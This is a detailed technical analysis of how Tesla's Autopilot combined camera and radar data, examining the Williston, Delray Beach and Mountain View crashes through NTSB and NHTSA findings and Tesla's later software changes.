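When both sensors report a stopped car, the situation the designers had in mind, the two rules give the same result. The agreement rule keeps the brakes off if only the camera reports the car, perhaps because the radar software has discarded the echo, or if the radar reports a solid object 80 meters ahead and the camera's classifier finds nothing there. If neither sensor reports the car, no rule for combining them can help.

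The camera and radar had to agree before the car would brake, but their agreement did not guarantee braking. Tesla told NHTSA that the system held back when the driver seemed to be steering or braking to avoid the crash. Shortly before the Williston crash became public, some Model S owners tested the emergency braking with a person as the obstacle, and in two of the tests the car sounded a warning but did not brake. In a statement that Electrek printed, Tesla said that emergency braking does not engage while the driver could still steer clear. A warning without braking therefore doesn't prove that the sensors disagreed.

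The software also has to determine whether two reports concern the same object, by matching their distance, direction and speed within some tolerance. At 100 meters, the radar's estimate of sideways position can be off by a lane's width, and the camera's estimate of distance by more than 10 meters. Height could not help much because many radars of the period did not measure it. If the tolerance is too tight, the software will treat the two sensors' reports of the same truck as two unconfirmed objects. In the earlier example, the radar would place the trailer at 100 meters and the camera would place it at 467.

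Tesla's method for setting those tolerances is not public. NHTSA asked the company to describe its fusion logic, but the answer is missing from the public copy, apparently redacted. The public documents also don't show whether the gentler braking of Traffic-Aware Cruise Control required the same agreement. NHTSA said only that the cruise control used information from both sensors.

### Why a second sensor did not reduce the misses

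Under this rule, the second sensor protects against false braking. The hypothetical radar in the previous section wrongly flagged 10,000 harmless objects over 100,000 kilometers. If the camera wrongly confirms only 100 of them, the car brakes falsely 100 times instead of 10,000, which is why a sensible engineer would choose the rule.

Requiring both sensors to agree can make the car miss more obstacles than it would with the camera alone, and never fewer. Suppose a car meets 1,000 real obstacles, of which the camera misses 100 and the radar misses 50. Under the agreement rule, the car fails to brake for at least 100 of them, and for 150 if the two sensors never miss the same one. If detection by either sensor were enough, it would fail to brake for at most 50.

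The total is lowest, at 100, when the camera also misses every obstacle the radar misses. For given miss rates, shared misses reduce the number of times a car with this rule fails to brake, because two misses on the same obstacle cause one failure instead of two. Under the either-sensor rule, the car fails to brake only when both sensors miss the same obstacle, so shared misses increase the number of failures.

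A crash without braking is therefore weak evidence of joint failure. The car does not brake in three of the table's four rows, and in two of those three, one sensor worked. NHTSA did give a reason to suspect that both sensors failed at Williston, as in the bottom row. The trailer's side was not a target for the camera, and its sideways motion was not the kind the radar was designed to detect. This reasoning relies on the design of the two channels, and a log of each channel's reports would be much stronger evidence.

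### Software 8.0 and braking on radar alone

Tesla proposed relaxing the rule in *Upgrading Autopilot*, a post published on September 11, 2016. Tesla wrote that the radar had been only a supplement to the camera. With version 8.0 of the software, the company now believed the radar could serve as "a primary control sensor without requiring the camera to confirm visual image recognition."

The problem with this was false braking. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told reporters that the company had not previously been confident it could solve it, according to Tech.co's *Elon Musk on Tesla’s Autopilot 8.0*. Tesla gave the example of a discarded soda can. If the can's concave bottom faces the car, it reflects so strongly that the can can look like a large obstacle.

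Tesla described three changes. The software would have access to six times as many radar objects from the same hardware, with more information about each. It would combine radar snapshots taken every tenth of a second and compare them with the car's speed and expected path, which helps filter out spurious reflections. It would also learn the locations of harmless objects.

Tesla considered that last part the hardest. Dips and rises in the road can make a bridge or sign look like an obstacle ahead, and GPS height was not accurate enough to tell whether the car would pass underneath. So the cars would begin by recording the positions of stationary radar objects without acting on them. Each car would compare when it would have braked with what its driver did, and send the result to Tesla. If several cars drove safely past an object, Tesla would add it to a "geocoded whitelist", a map of reflectors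 that should not trigger braking.

Once the data indicated that false braking would be rare, the cars would start to brake mildly on radar alone. The braking force would rise with the software's confidence that a collision was coming and reach full strength at about 99.99 percent.

A map of this kind helps with the worst part of the problem, signs and bridges, because they stay in place. If it covered 99 percent of the 10,000 harmless objects in the invented example, 100 false brakings would remain for every 10 real obstacles. At 99.9 percent, 10 would remain, as many as there are real obstacles. The map doesn't help with soda cans, so the system has to handle those by comparing successive snapshots.

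The map also causes the system to miss some obstacles. Robohub, a robotics site, pointed out that a car stalled under a mapped bridge or sign remains a problem, because its echo comes from a place where the map already records a harmless one. A fixed barrier where an exit splits from a highway might be another problem. Thousands of cars pass it safely, so by Tesla's description it could qualify for the list, even though a car that drifted out of its lane would hit it. Tesla did not say how it would treat such cases.

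The press made the change sound more complete than Tesla's post did. The headline of *Tesla Shifting Autopilot from Camera to Radar-Based Sensing* (Morris, 2016) described a switch from one sensor to the other, and *Tesla updates software to improve radar* (2016) reported that the update made the cars rely more on radar than on cameras. *Tesla says it's improving Autopilot by boosting radar* (Fowler, 2016) reported Musk's claim that the update would dramatically reduce crashes, and Tech.co quoted him as saying he believed it would have saved the Williston driver. But Tesla had made radar-only braking depend on data its fleet had yet to collect.

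It is unclear whether Tesla ever switched this on in these cars. The NTSB's account of version 8 covers the driver's display and the warnings about hands on the wheel. NHTSA mentioned "several enhancements" to emergency braking and cruise control, but in January 2017, four months after the release, it still described the agreement rule in the present tense. It may have been describing the cars as they were at the time of the crash. This matters for the Culver City crash, in which a car with the first hardware hit a fire truck 16 months after the update.

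Other changes in the release were more immediate. According to the notes reproduced in Electrek's *Tesla releases the details of its new radar processing technology*, Traffic-Aware Cruise Control now applied the brakes faster, and the system used radar echoes to track two cars ahead. The radar change was meant to improve the response to a cut-out, since a radar signal can bounce under the car in front and return from the one beyond it.

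The notes do not list "In-Path Stationary Object" braking, which NHTSA included among the updates since October 2015 without giving a version. It may be the feature that Tesla dated to January 2016, which looked for interruptions of the ground plane, but no public document connects the two. If they are the same, the Williston car probably had it, because the car was running version 7.1 and Electrek placed the feature in that release.

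### Detecting an obstacle without naming it

Tesla's ground-plane test is one of a family of methods that check only whether something solid is in the way. Free-space estimation marks the road that appears clear and treats its far edge as the limit of safe travel. Occupancy estimation divides the space around the car into small blocks and estimates whether each is filled. Either method could in principle stop a car for a crash attenuator, even if no classifier has a category for it.

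A high trailer is a hard case for free-space estimation because the road remains visible underneath it. With the dimensions used earlier, a camera 100 meters from the trailer can see the road under the trailer's edge out to 467 meters. Only the wheels interrupt the ground plane, and they may be outside the car's lane. Software that looks for the first break in the road could mark the lane as open well past the trailer. Occupancy estimation avoids this error because the trailer fills the blocks at windshield height, but it must estimate the distance correctly.

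One way to do that is to compare images taken from different places and triangulate. VSI Labs describes a Mobileye method called VIDAR, which produces a three-dimensional estimate from several views of the scene. With only a forward camera, the different views come from the car's own motion, and they differ least for objects straight ahead. If a stopped trailer 100 meters away has a mark one meter above the camera's line of travel, the mark shifts by 0.02 degrees in the tenth of a second it takes the car to move 3.3 meters. That is about half a pixel for a camera that spreads 50 degrees over 1,280 pixels. Over a full second the shift is about seven pixels, but the car travels 33 meters in that time. A blank white panel may have no mark to follow.

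Distance is harder to estimate when the object is moving. A truck crossing at 5 meters per second shifts by almost 0.3 degrees in that tenth of a second, about fifteen times as much as the stationary mark. Software that assumes the scene is still will attribute that shift to the truck's distance and get the distance badly wrong.

A neural network can instead infer distance from an object's appearance. VSI Labs describes one that Mobileye applied to objects of any kind. It was trained against sensors that measure range directly. The network does not need a label for the object, but it may still estimate the wrong distance for an object unlike anything in its training data.

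Dropping the class label also removes a filter against false alarms. Software that no longer identifies objects can mistake steam, a drifting plastic bag or a sharp shadow for an obstacle. In 2016, Tesla guarded against this by requiring a matching radar signature, so both sensors had to agree again. Tesla described wood and painted plastic as almost transparent to radar, so radar might never confirm an obstacle made of either.

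## Crash reports: cars that drove under crossing trailers

Two Teslas on Autopilot drove under semitrailers crossing their paths, one at Williston in 2016 and the other at Delray Beach in 2019. Neither car slowed, and in both crashes the trailer sheared off the roof. The first crash happened on a sunny afternoon and the second before dawn, and the cars had different generations of cameras and software. An explanation that depends on the light or on one camera model can therefore account for at most one of the crashes.

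### Williston, May 7, 2016

The Model S was heading east on US-27A, a divided four-lane highway with a speed limit of 65 mph. A truck coming the other way turned left across the car's lanes toward a side road. The car hit the right side of the trailer at 74 mph, passed underneath and traveled another 277 meters, through two fences and into a utility pole. The airbags inflated only when the car hit the pole 8.4 seconds later, most likely because the trailer had barely slowed it.

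The NTSB reconstructed the approach from data Tesla downloaded from the car. The driver raised the cruise speed to 74 mph 1 minute 51 seconds before the crash, and the car recorded no action by him after that. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control had detected a vehicle ahead seven times during the trip, so the sensors had been working. For the last 1 minute 35 seconds, it detected no vehicle and held the set speed. The car gave no forward collision warning and did not brake, and the NTSB found no record that it had identified the truck as a moving hazard or a stationary object.

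The investigators' factual files contained no sign that the driver had switched off the warning or automatic emergency braking (AEB), according to the summary in *Tesla Autopilot Crash Probe Report Released* (Mays, 2017). The car was also not going too fast for the warning, which worked at speeds from 5 to 85 mph.

An attentive driver would have had plenty of time to react. The NTSB calculated a sight distance of 345 meters from a crest in the road, or up to 10.4 seconds at 74 mph. NHTSA's crash investigators tested the view with a similar car and truck. Herrera (2018), in *Special Crash Investigations Program*, reported that the top of the truck came into view at 432 meters and the whole truck at 293 meters, and estimated that the driver had about seven seconds.

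The truck was in the car's lane for much less time than it was in view. The car hit the trailer about 14 meters behind the front of the tractor. If the truck was crossing at 11 mph, the truck speed investigators later measured at Delray Beach, its front reached the car's path about 2.8 seconds before the impact, when the car was 93 meters away. A hard emergency stop from 74 mph takes about 62 meters, so the software would have had about a second to confirm the truck and start braking. TACC needs about 111 meters to stop the car, so it would have had to predict where the truck was going and brake before the truck reached the car's path. A person who sees a truck turning across the median makes that prediction easily.

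The truck's actual speed is unknown. The tractor was moved the day after the crash, and investigators could no longer retrieve the relevant data from its engine computer. Accounts of the turn also conflict. The truck driver first told NHTSA's investigators that he had not seen the Tesla. He later said the road was clear when he began to turn, and he noticed the car come over the crest as he accelerated. A driver behind him told the NTSB that the car came over the crest before the truck began its turn. If the truck driver's later account is right, the truck took at least 6.8 seconds to cover the 22 meters of its turn, an average of about 7 mph or less. It may have moved faster if the other driver is right.

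### Why a crossing truck resembles a fixed object to radar

A radar's Doppler measurement captures only motion toward or away from the radar. When a truck crosses the car's path at a right angle, its speed toward or away from the radar is v sin θ, where v is the truck's speed and θ is the angle between the car's direction of travel and a line from the car to the truck. The table applies this formula to a truck moving at 11 mph, with the car 100 meters from the crossing point.

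| Angle from the car's path | Distance to the side | Speed toward the radar |
|---|---|---|
| 10 degrees | 17.6 m | 1.9 mph |
| 5 degrees | 8.7 m | 1.0 mph |
| 2 degrees | 3.5 m | 0.4 mph |
| 0 degrees | 0 m | 0 mph |

The car's own motion accounts for most of the closing speed. At 69 mph, the car approaches a signpost 5 degrees off its path at 68.7 mph and the truck at 69.7 mph. After the software subtracts the car's motion, the signpost's remaining speed is zero and the truck's is about 1 mph, or 0.43 meters per second.

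A good radar can measure a difference that small. Continental's ARS 408-21 could separate two objects whose speeds differed by about 0.1 meters per second. But if the car's estimate of its own speed is off by 1 percent, every signpost appears to move at 0.3 meters per second, so designers must allow a margin around zero. With a margin of 1 meter per second, for example, the software would group the truck with the signposts. The evidence of motion also weakens at the worst moment, because the truck's own speed toward the radar falls to zero as it moves directly in front of the car.

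A trailer's long flat side adds to the problem because it reflects radio waves somewhat like a mirror. The strongest echo comes from whichever part of the side faces the radar squarely. As the trailer crosses, the next part moves into that position and returns an echo from the same distance, so the echo resembles one from a wall even though the trailer is moving. The wheels and frame also produce echoes, but these are probably weaker.

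A panel at an angle reflects most of the radar signal away from the car. The side road at Williston met the highway at 109 degrees, so a trailer lined up with the side road would have been 19 degrees from perpendicular to the highway. The truck was still turning and its exact angle is unknown, so the radar may have received a strong echo that looked stationary, or only a weak one.

Measuring height would have done little to help the radar tell a trailer from an overhead sign. Seen from 100 meters away by a radar mounted half a meter above the road, a trailer side that extends from 1.1 to 4.1 meters above the road is about 0.3 to 2.1 degrees above the horizontal. That is not far below a sign gantry, which is at 2.9 degrees.

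### The white trailer and the bright sky

Tesla gave its first public explanation on June 30, 2016, saying that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed "the white side of the tractor trailer against a brightly lit sky" (quoted in The Daily Beast, 2016). The car's data does not show what the driver noticed. Of the car's sensors, the explanation covers only the camera, since brightness does not affect radar.

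The NTSB found that the sun was high and behind the car, and the witness said that sun glare was not a problem, so sunlight probably didn't shine into the lens. These findings don't rule out the low contrast that Tesla described, which can occur without glare. A sun behind the car would have lit the side of the trailer facing the camera, and a sunlit white panel can be about as bright as the sky.

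The slope of the road is a better reason for doubt. The car was driving down a grade of about 2.15 percent, so its camera was higher relative to the trailer than it would have been on a flat road. The following estimates are for an even slope, a camera 1.4 meters above the road and a trailer 4.1 meters tall, a common height in the United States. At 200 meters, the camera would have viewed the whole trailer from slightly above, against road, fields or trees. At 100 meters, only about the top fifth of the trailer's side panel could have had sky behind it. That share reached half at roughly 55 meters, when the car was already too close to stop.

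By this estimate, the sky could have hidden part of the trailer, but probably not most of it while there was still time to avoid the crash by braking. A pale road or haze might also have reduced the contrast, so the explanation can't be ruled out. Images from the approach would settle this, but investigators recovered none.

Tesla also said that the trailer's high ride height and its position across the road had contributed to the crash (Fortune, 2016). Fortune noted a similar crash in Utah, where a Model S moving by itself at low speed, under a feature called Summon, ran its windshield into the overhanging tail of a trailer. The comparison is loose because the car was empty and Summon is a different function from Autopilot, but the Utah crash suggests that a high trailer could be a problem even without a bright sky or highway speed.

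### Did the radar detect the trailer?

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, gave a separate explanation for the radar in a tweet just after the crash became public. He said that the radar "tunes out" anything resembling an overhead road sign so that the car does not brake needlessly, according to an Associated Press story in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald. Experts took this to mean that the radar had probably missed the trailer.

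In late July, Tesla's engineers told Senate Commerce Committee staff that they were considering two explanations for the crash, according to a person familiar with the briefing whom Reuters quoted in Fortune's *Tesla Is Mulling Over a Pair of Theories to Explain Autopilot Crash* (2016). Either the camera and radar had both failed to detect the trailer, or the radar had detected it but the system had dismissed the signal as coming from a structure such as a bridge. According to CBS News' *Tesla Looking At Cameras, Radar In Deadly Autopilot Crash*, the cameras missed the truck under both explanations.

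Tesla did not confirm this account. It said only that it had not suggested the cameras or radar "caused" the accident, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla Searching for Explanation of Tesla Autopilot Crash* (2016).

If the system discounted the radar signal, it could have done so in two ways, and only the first is a joint failure. The radar's own software may have dropped the echo because it resembled one from a sign, in which case both the radar channel and the camera missed the truck. Or the radar channel may have detected the truck, and the braking software ignored the detection because the camera had not confirmed it. In that case the radar channel worked, and the car did not brake because the software required both sensors to agree. The published descriptions of the briefing are consistent with either explanation.

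Twelve weeks after the crash, Tesla was still undecided, even though it could read the car's data. The most likely reason is that the car had not stored each sensor's output.

Musk's plans for the radar suggest that Tesla's old software may have been discarding usable echoes. Morris (2016), in *Tesla is Rethinking Its Radar System to Better Prevent Crashes*, reported a July tweet in which Musk said Tesla was working on using the radar "decoupled from camera" to build a coarse three-dimensional picture of the road. In September, he said the company was confident that the revised system could detect anything metallic or dense and start braking for it (Fortune, 2016). These plans don't show that the radar had a usable echo at Williston, because Tesla would have wanted better radar software either way.

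### NHTSA's explanation

NHTSA's explanation is that neither the camera nor the radar was designed for the side of a crossing trailer. If that is right, the system should have trouble with crossing trailers of any color, in any light.

In NHTSA's 2016 track tests, neither the Tesla nor a Mercedes responded effectively to a crossing target. Tesla told Senate staff that cross traffic remained a challenge for automated driving, according to a person familiar with the briefing who was quoted in the Las Vegas Sun.

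The design limit shared by the camera and radar is a plausible common cause, but NHTSA did not publish the output of either one during the approach. The camera software could have rejected the trailer while the radar detected it, or the radar software could have dropped a target that the camera had briefly detected.

The NTSB concluded that the system "was not designed to, and did not, identify the truck crossing the car's path." This finding covers the combined system, so it also doesn't show how the camera and radar each performed. The NTSB also concluded that nobody could independently analyze or verify data from such systems without the manufacturer's involvement.

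### Delray Beach, March 1, 2019

At 6:17 a.m., a 2018 Model 3 was heading south on US 441 at 69 mph in a 55 mph zone. A truck came out of a farm driveway on the right, slowed at the stop sign without stopping completely, and began to cross the southbound lanes toward the median. The truck driver said he saw two cars approaching and thought one had flickered its headlights to let him go. One car passed in front of the truck. About four seconds later, the Tesla hit the left side of the trailer, went under it, and coasted 512 meters before stopping in the median.

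The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, published in January 2020, reports that the driver switched on TACC 12.3 seconds before the impact and Autosteer 2.4 seconds later, so Autopilot was active for 9.9 seconds. The car detected no hands on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds. At the car's speed, the first reminder to hold the wheel would have come only after about 25 seconds. The car gave no collision warning, and neither the car nor the driver braked.

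This car ran on later Tesla hardware than the Williston car and had a radar and eight cameras, three of them facing forward, while the Williston car had one forward camera. The crash happened 27 minutes before sunrise, so a white trailer against a bright sky cannot explain it. Darkness may have caused difficulties for the cameras, though the trailer had reflective tape along its lower edge, and its side lights worked when investigators inspected it.

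The system also had less time than at Williston. Judging by the truck's dimensions and estimated speed of 11 mph, its front entered the Tesla's path about 2.7 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 82 meters away. An emergency stop at 0.9 g from 69 mph takes about 54 meters, so the system had roughly 0.9 seconds to react and still prevent the crash. TACC, which can brake at no more than 0.5 g, could not have stopped the car in 82 meters, but braking at that limit for the whole distance would have cut the speed to about 27 mph.

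### What the camera and radar reported at Delray Beach

Tesla gave the NTSB about six seconds of video from the forward camera, which is more than investigators had at Williston. The video shows the truck crossing in front of the car, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to take evasive action. Since the camera recorded the truck, the problem on the camera side was at least partly in how the software interpreted the images.

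Tesla told investigators that the vision system "did not consistently detect and track the truck as an object or threat." It also said that no object detected by the vision system ever matched the radar data. Tesla's automatic emergency braking required such a match, so the car did not brake.

The word "consistently" suggests that the vision system detected the truck some of the time. If so, the camera channel did not miss the truck completely, although an intermittent detection may be no more useful than a late one.

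Tesla's statement about the radar is harder to interpret, because several things could have prevented a match. The radar software may have discarded the truck as a stationary object, or the radar may have reported the truck only when the camera software had lost it. The radar and camera may also have reported it at the same moment, but in positions too far apart for the software to treat the reports as one object. This could easily happen with a long trailer, because the radar may locate the part of the panel that faces it while the camera estimates the position of the whole vehicle.

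The radar channel missed the truck only if the radar software discarded it. In the other two cases, each sensor had some information about the truck, and the fusion software failed to combine it. The NTSB did not report what the radar data contained, so the crash isn't a proven joint failure. The crash is still good evidence that the agreement rule mattered, because Tesla itself described the missing match.

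Tesla also said, more generally, that the warning and emergency braking were not designed to activate for crossing traffic or to prevent crashes at high speeds. This means crossing traffic was not the only limit at Delray Beach. The point about speed is new, since investigators of the Williston crash had found that the warning on that car worked up to 85 mph. Tesla's statement and that finding can both be true, because a system may warn at a speed from which it cannot stop in time.

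The crashes favor NHTSA's explanation over the bright-sky explanation. The lighting, cameras and software differed, but in each crash a trailer was crossing and the system didn't respond. Another Tesla hit a crossing truck in Warrenton, Virginia, in 2023. A few crashes can't show how often the system failed to slow down in time for crossing trucks, because nobody reported the times it succeeded.

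### The probable causes

The NTSB did not name the sensors in the probable cause of either crash. Its Williston report discussed the lack of warning and braking under the heading "Factors Not Affecting the Crash," along with matters such as driver fatigue and the vehicles' mechanical condition. The NTSB treated the failure to respond as a known limit of the technology and asked why two people had not prevented the crash.

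The NTSB attributed both crashes to the truck driver's failure to yield the right of way and the car driver's inattention. It found that the car drivers were inattentive because they relied too much on the automation, and that they did not react to the trucks as a result. For Williston, it found that Autopilot's operational design had contributed to the overreliance by letting the driver disengage for long periods and use the system in ways that went against Tesla's guidance and warnings.

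The NTSB found that Tesla contributed to the Delray Beach crash by designing Autopilot in a way that let the driver disengage from driving, and by failing to limit the system to the conditions it was designed for. It also partly blamed NHTSA for not developing a way to verify that manufacturers had built in such limits.

The evidence of overreliance on Autopilot is much stronger for the Williston crash than for the Delray Beach crash. At Williston, Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of a 41-minute trip, and the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. At Delray Beach, the NTSB found that the car detected no force on the wheel for 7.7 seconds and that the driver did not react to a truck in plain view. He was probably inattentive, but the reason is less clear. His wife described him as vigilant when he used Autopilot.

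### No defect, but a design that contributed

NHTSA's investigation of the Williston crash covered 43,781 cars. The agency examined whether the braking and Autopilot systems had worked as designed. It also considered how drivers might misuse them, because foreseeable misuse that creates an unreasonable risk can count as a safety defect. It ordered Tesla to explain which kinds of misuse the company had considered. Tesla's engineers had considered that drivers might stop paying attention or fall asleep.

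NHTSA found no defect in the systems' design or performance and concluded that Tesla appeared to have dealt with the unreasonable risk. It described a distraction of more than seven seconds, like the one at Williston, as uncommon but foreseeable. It also wrote that manufacturers have a responsibility to design for inattentive drivers, since many owners don't read the manual.

The NTSB judged the same safeguards differently. It faulted the steering-wheel check and objected that drivers could use Autopilot on roads Tesla had not intended it for. Tesla's manual said Autosteer was for highways and limited-access roads, but the software treated US-27A as a "preferred" road, where the car could go up to 90 mph, even though other traffic could cross it. Christopher Hart, a member of the NTSB's board, pointed out in a concurring statement that US-27A is arguably a highway, so even a driver who had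 read the manual might have thought Autopilot was suitable there.

NHTSA's position is easier to defend if drivers pay attention when told to. In the Williston crash, the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds, which is a reason to doubt that drivers do.

In 2017, the NTSB asked Tesla and five other manufacturers to restrict their systems to suitable roads. Tesla had not officially replied when the NTSB published its brief on the Delray Beach crash, which happened on a stretch of US 441 with 34 intersecting roads and driveways in five miles. During the Mountain View investigation, Tesla told the NTSB that such limits did not apply to Level 2 systems because "the driver determines the acceptable operating environment." NHTSA told the NTSB that it had no current plans to develop a way to check whether manufacturers set these limits. The agency said it would act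 if it found a defect trend or an incident in which a system did not perform as designed. Under that policy, a system that was never designed to brake for crossing trucks could fail to do so again without giving NHTSA a reason to act.

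## Crash report: the highway barrier at Mountain View

Autopilot created the danger at Mountain View by steering a Model X out of its lane and toward a concrete barrier, whereas at Williston and Delray Beach a truck driver had pulled out in front of the car. The Model X did not brake or warn the driver about the crash attenuator in front of the barrier.

On the morning of March 23, 2018, the car was heading south on US-101 in the second lane from the left. The leftmost lane was about to split off toward State Route 85. A gore, which is a paved wedge not meant for driving, separated the two lanes and had a white line along each side. It began 630 feet before the attenuator and was 17.5 feet wide where it reached the attenuator.

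### The last seven seconds

The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) reconstructs the approach from data the car stored once a second. The driver had set Traffic-Aware Cruise Control (TACC) to 75 mph, but the car was following a slower sedan. The NTSB estimated the distances to the attenuator from the recorded speeds.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Distance to attenuator (feet) | Distance to vehicle ahead (feet) | Steering wheel angle |
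|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 | 64.2 | 654 | 84 | 1.6° left |
| 5.9 | 64.1 | 560 | 82 | 5.6° left |
| 4.9 | 63.1 | 466 | 80 | 0.8° left |
| 3.9 | 61.9 | 375 | none detected | 0.3° right |
| 2.9 | 62.4 | 284 | none detected | 1.1° right |
| 1.9 | 65.3 | 190 | none detected | 1.0° right |
| 0.9 | 68.4 | 92 | none detected | 3.8° left |
| 0 | 70.8 | 0 | no data | no data |

Autosteer turned left just after the gore began. Two seconds later the car was roughly in the middle of it. If the gore widened evenly, it was about 7 feet wide at that point, barely wider than a Model X.

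The sedan had stayed in its lane, as a dashcam in another vehicle showed. With no vehicle ahead, TACC accelerated toward 75 mph. The extra 9 mph raised the car's energy at impact by about 31 percent. Forward collision warning (FCW) gave no alert, automatic emergency braking (AEB) did not activate, and the driver neither braked nor steered away. (The NTSB's preliminary report had put the start of the acceleration at 3 seconds before impact, according to The Truth About Cars' *NTSB Report Says Tesla Was Accelerating at Time of Fatal Mountain View* (2018).)

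The car had more time to react than in the Florida crashes. When it began to accelerate, the attenuator was 375 feet ahead. TACC needs about 255 feet to stop from 62 mph at 0.5 g, and an emergency stop at 0.9 g takes about 140 feet. The emergency system therefore had around two and a half seconds to detect the attenuator and still prevent the crash, compared with about one second for each of the trailers. The attenuator was also stationary, so the software did not have to predict its path.

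### Following the wrong lines

The line between the car's lane and the gore was worn and faded along the first half of the gore, and the line on the far side of the gore was easier to see. Tesla's engineers suspected that Autosteer had briefly lost its prediction of the lane, had picked up the stronger line, or both.

The NTSB's report gives no confidence values for the lane lines, but *Tesla crash* (Wagman, 2020) gives a more detailed account of what the NTSB said about them. In that account, Autosteer tracked the lines on both sides until about five seconds before the crash, then lost them and began following lines to the left. About 3.5 seconds before impact, when the car was already near the center of the gore, Autosteer picked up a "right high-confidence lane line." The car recorded the wheel turning left 5.9 seconds before impact, slightly earlier than Wagman's account puts the loss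 of the lines, but the timings are too coarse to establish which came first.

The software's confidence in that line may well have been justified, since the gore had a real painted line on its right. But the software wrongly treated the space beside the line as a lane. A confidence score for a line doesn't measure whether the car is where it should be.

The NTSB could not determine exactly why Autosteer turned left. The sun was about 6 degrees to the left of where the camera pointed and 26 degrees above the horizon, but the investigators could not tell how much it affected the camera. When they drove the route a few days later, they found only minor glare and could easily see the lines. They attributed the error to limitations in the software that processed the images.

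Autopilot had probably made this error before. On March 19, the driver wrote to a friend that Autopilot "almost led me to hit the median again this morning." The car's data for that day and for February 27 show Autosteer turning left, apparently near the same gore, and the driver correcting it within two seconds. His family's lawyers later cited Tesla data showing eleven swerves in a similar location, according to a news story reposted by the AI Incident Database. The NTSB had examined only 15 days of data and said it might have missed other incidents, so the two counts don't necessarily conflict.

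If the same place confused the software on several mornings, an average error rate over all highways would be a poor estimate of the risk there. People seem to have had trouble there too. Vehicles had struck the attenuator at least five times in the previous three years, and it had needed more than twice as many repairs as any other left-exit attenuator in that highway district.

### What "not designed to" means

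The NTSB treated the lack of warning and braking as a separate failure. It concluded that the collision avoidance systems "were not designed to, and did not, detect the crash attenuator."

The NTSB did not report a malfunction, such as the radar ceasing to transmit or the software freezing. Tesla had designed and tested FCW and AEB to recognize vehicles ahead in the same lane, within a certain range of speeds, so every part could have worked as intended and the car would still have hit the attenuator.

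Replacing parts can't fix a problem of this kind, and another car with the same design would probably do the same thing. Tests that use only the objects in the specification won't reveal it. The 2017 Model X had met NHTSA's criteria for both functions in tests at up to 45 mph, with only vehicles as targets. The NTSB concluded that cars with driving automation need collision avoidance that can handle roadside hardware at high speed, and it asked NHTSA to add such obstacles to its tests.

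The steering error is harder to classify. Autosteer is meant to keep the car in its lane, but Tesla told drivers not to use it on highways where lane markings were "absent, faded, or ambiguous." By that standard, Autosteer was also not designed for the first half of this gore. The manual contained more than 50 warnings about the limits of Autopilot's features. A manufacturer that lists enough exclusions can describe almost any failure as a known limitation, which is a reason not to give the phrase "not designed to" too much weight.

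### One camera for steering and for braking

Autosteer relied on the vision system to find the lane, and forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking used the camera together with the radar. A single vision error could therefore, in principle, steer the car toward an obstacle and also keep the car from detecting it. This is an inference from the design, and the NTSB did not say it happened.

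Glare is the most plausible cause of such an error, since it can hide both a painted line and a barrier. But according to Wagman, the software was tracking the lines on both sides of the gore about 3.5 seconds before impact, so the image was apparently clear enough to use while the attenuator was straight ahead.

The NTSB also explained the two failures differently. The lane software followed the wrong lines, while the collision avoidance software was not built to recognize an attenuator. Better lane detection would have kept the car out of the gore, but it would not have helped the car recognize the attenuator. A driver who steered into the gore by hand would probably have received no warning either. The two functions shared a camera, but the evidence does not show that the same error caused both failures.

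The road is a more likely common cause of the steering and braking failures. Software can easily mistake the two diverging lines of a gore for the edges of a lane, and highway departments put barriers and attenuators in gores. A steering error there therefore tends to send the car toward the kind of object its emergency braking was not designed to detect. A second camera used only for braking would not have removed this link if its software also recognized only vehicles.

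The steering error also made the second failure worse. While the car stayed in its lane, the sedan ahead limited it to about 64 mph. Once the car left the lane, the sedan was no longer in its path, so TACC could accelerate.

### What the report leaves out about the radar

The NTSB did not report whether the radar detected the attenuator, and the car data it listed did not include each sensor's output. The entry for a vehicle ahead stayed blank after the car entered the gore, so TACC never treated the attenuator as something to slow down for.

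Sensor range was probably not the problem. According to Tesla's manual, the forward collision warning sensors monitored up to 525 feet ahead, and the attenuator was well within that distance when the car began to accelerate.

The attenuator and the barrier behind it probably reflected some of the radar signal. As with the trailers, the radar software may have discarded that reflection as coming from a stationary object, or the radar may have reported an object that the camera never confirmed. Only the first case would be a joint failure, and the NTSB's finding that the system did not detect the attenuator is consistent with both. The agreement rule probably applied in this crash, since Tesla's account of Delray Beach suggests that its later hardware also used the rule.

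### Tesla's software changes

The NTSB listed three software changes in an appendix on Tesla's post-crash changes, but Tesla had released one of them, firmware 2018.10.4, on March 14, nine days before the crash. Tesla tried 13 times to send it to this car, and each attempt failed because of a poor connection.

That update contained a new vision system called Hydranet. Tesla meant it to recognize faded lane markings, slopes and sharper curves more reliably, and to predict the car's path better. It also changed how the software estimated depth, detected vehicles and matched camera objects with radar objects. Most of these changes addressed the kind of error that put the car in the gore. The NTSB said it was unknown whether better lane detection would have prevented the crash.

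The other two changes arrived in June 2018 with firmware 2018.23. One made the car alert the driver immediately if it detected no hands on the wheel and either found an unusual lane line or had neither a valid lane line nor a vehicle ahead. At Mountain View, the car was still detecting the sedan 4.9 seconds before impact and had detected a lane line again by about 3.5 seconds before impact, so it could have lacked both for at most about 1.4 seconds. The car would have alerted the driver earlier only if the software had classified the gore's lines as unusual.

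The third change, "Drivable Space," was aimed at the second failure. It uses free-space estimation, so it might respond to an attenuator that the software can't identify. When the car approaches the edge of the clear road, it sounds a chime and brakes as hard as it can.

Drivable Space uses the camera "without radar fusion." Tesla had announced plans in 2016 to let the radar trigger braking without the camera, and two years later it let the camera trigger braking without the radar. Both changes relaxed the requirement that the two sensors agree, which suggests that Tesla saw this requirement as part of the problem, at least for unfamiliar objects. The changes don't show what the radar detected at Mountain View.

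The new function could warn up to 2.5 seconds before a collision. At that point in the Mountain View crash, the car was roughly 245 feet from the attenuator, traveling at about 63 mph. Braking at 0.9 g would have stopped it in about 150 feet. If the software had found the boundary only 0.9 seconds before impact, the car would still have hit the attenuator at about 47 mph. The NTSB wrote that the function was mainly meant to warn drivers and make crashes less severe, not to prevent every crash at highway speed.

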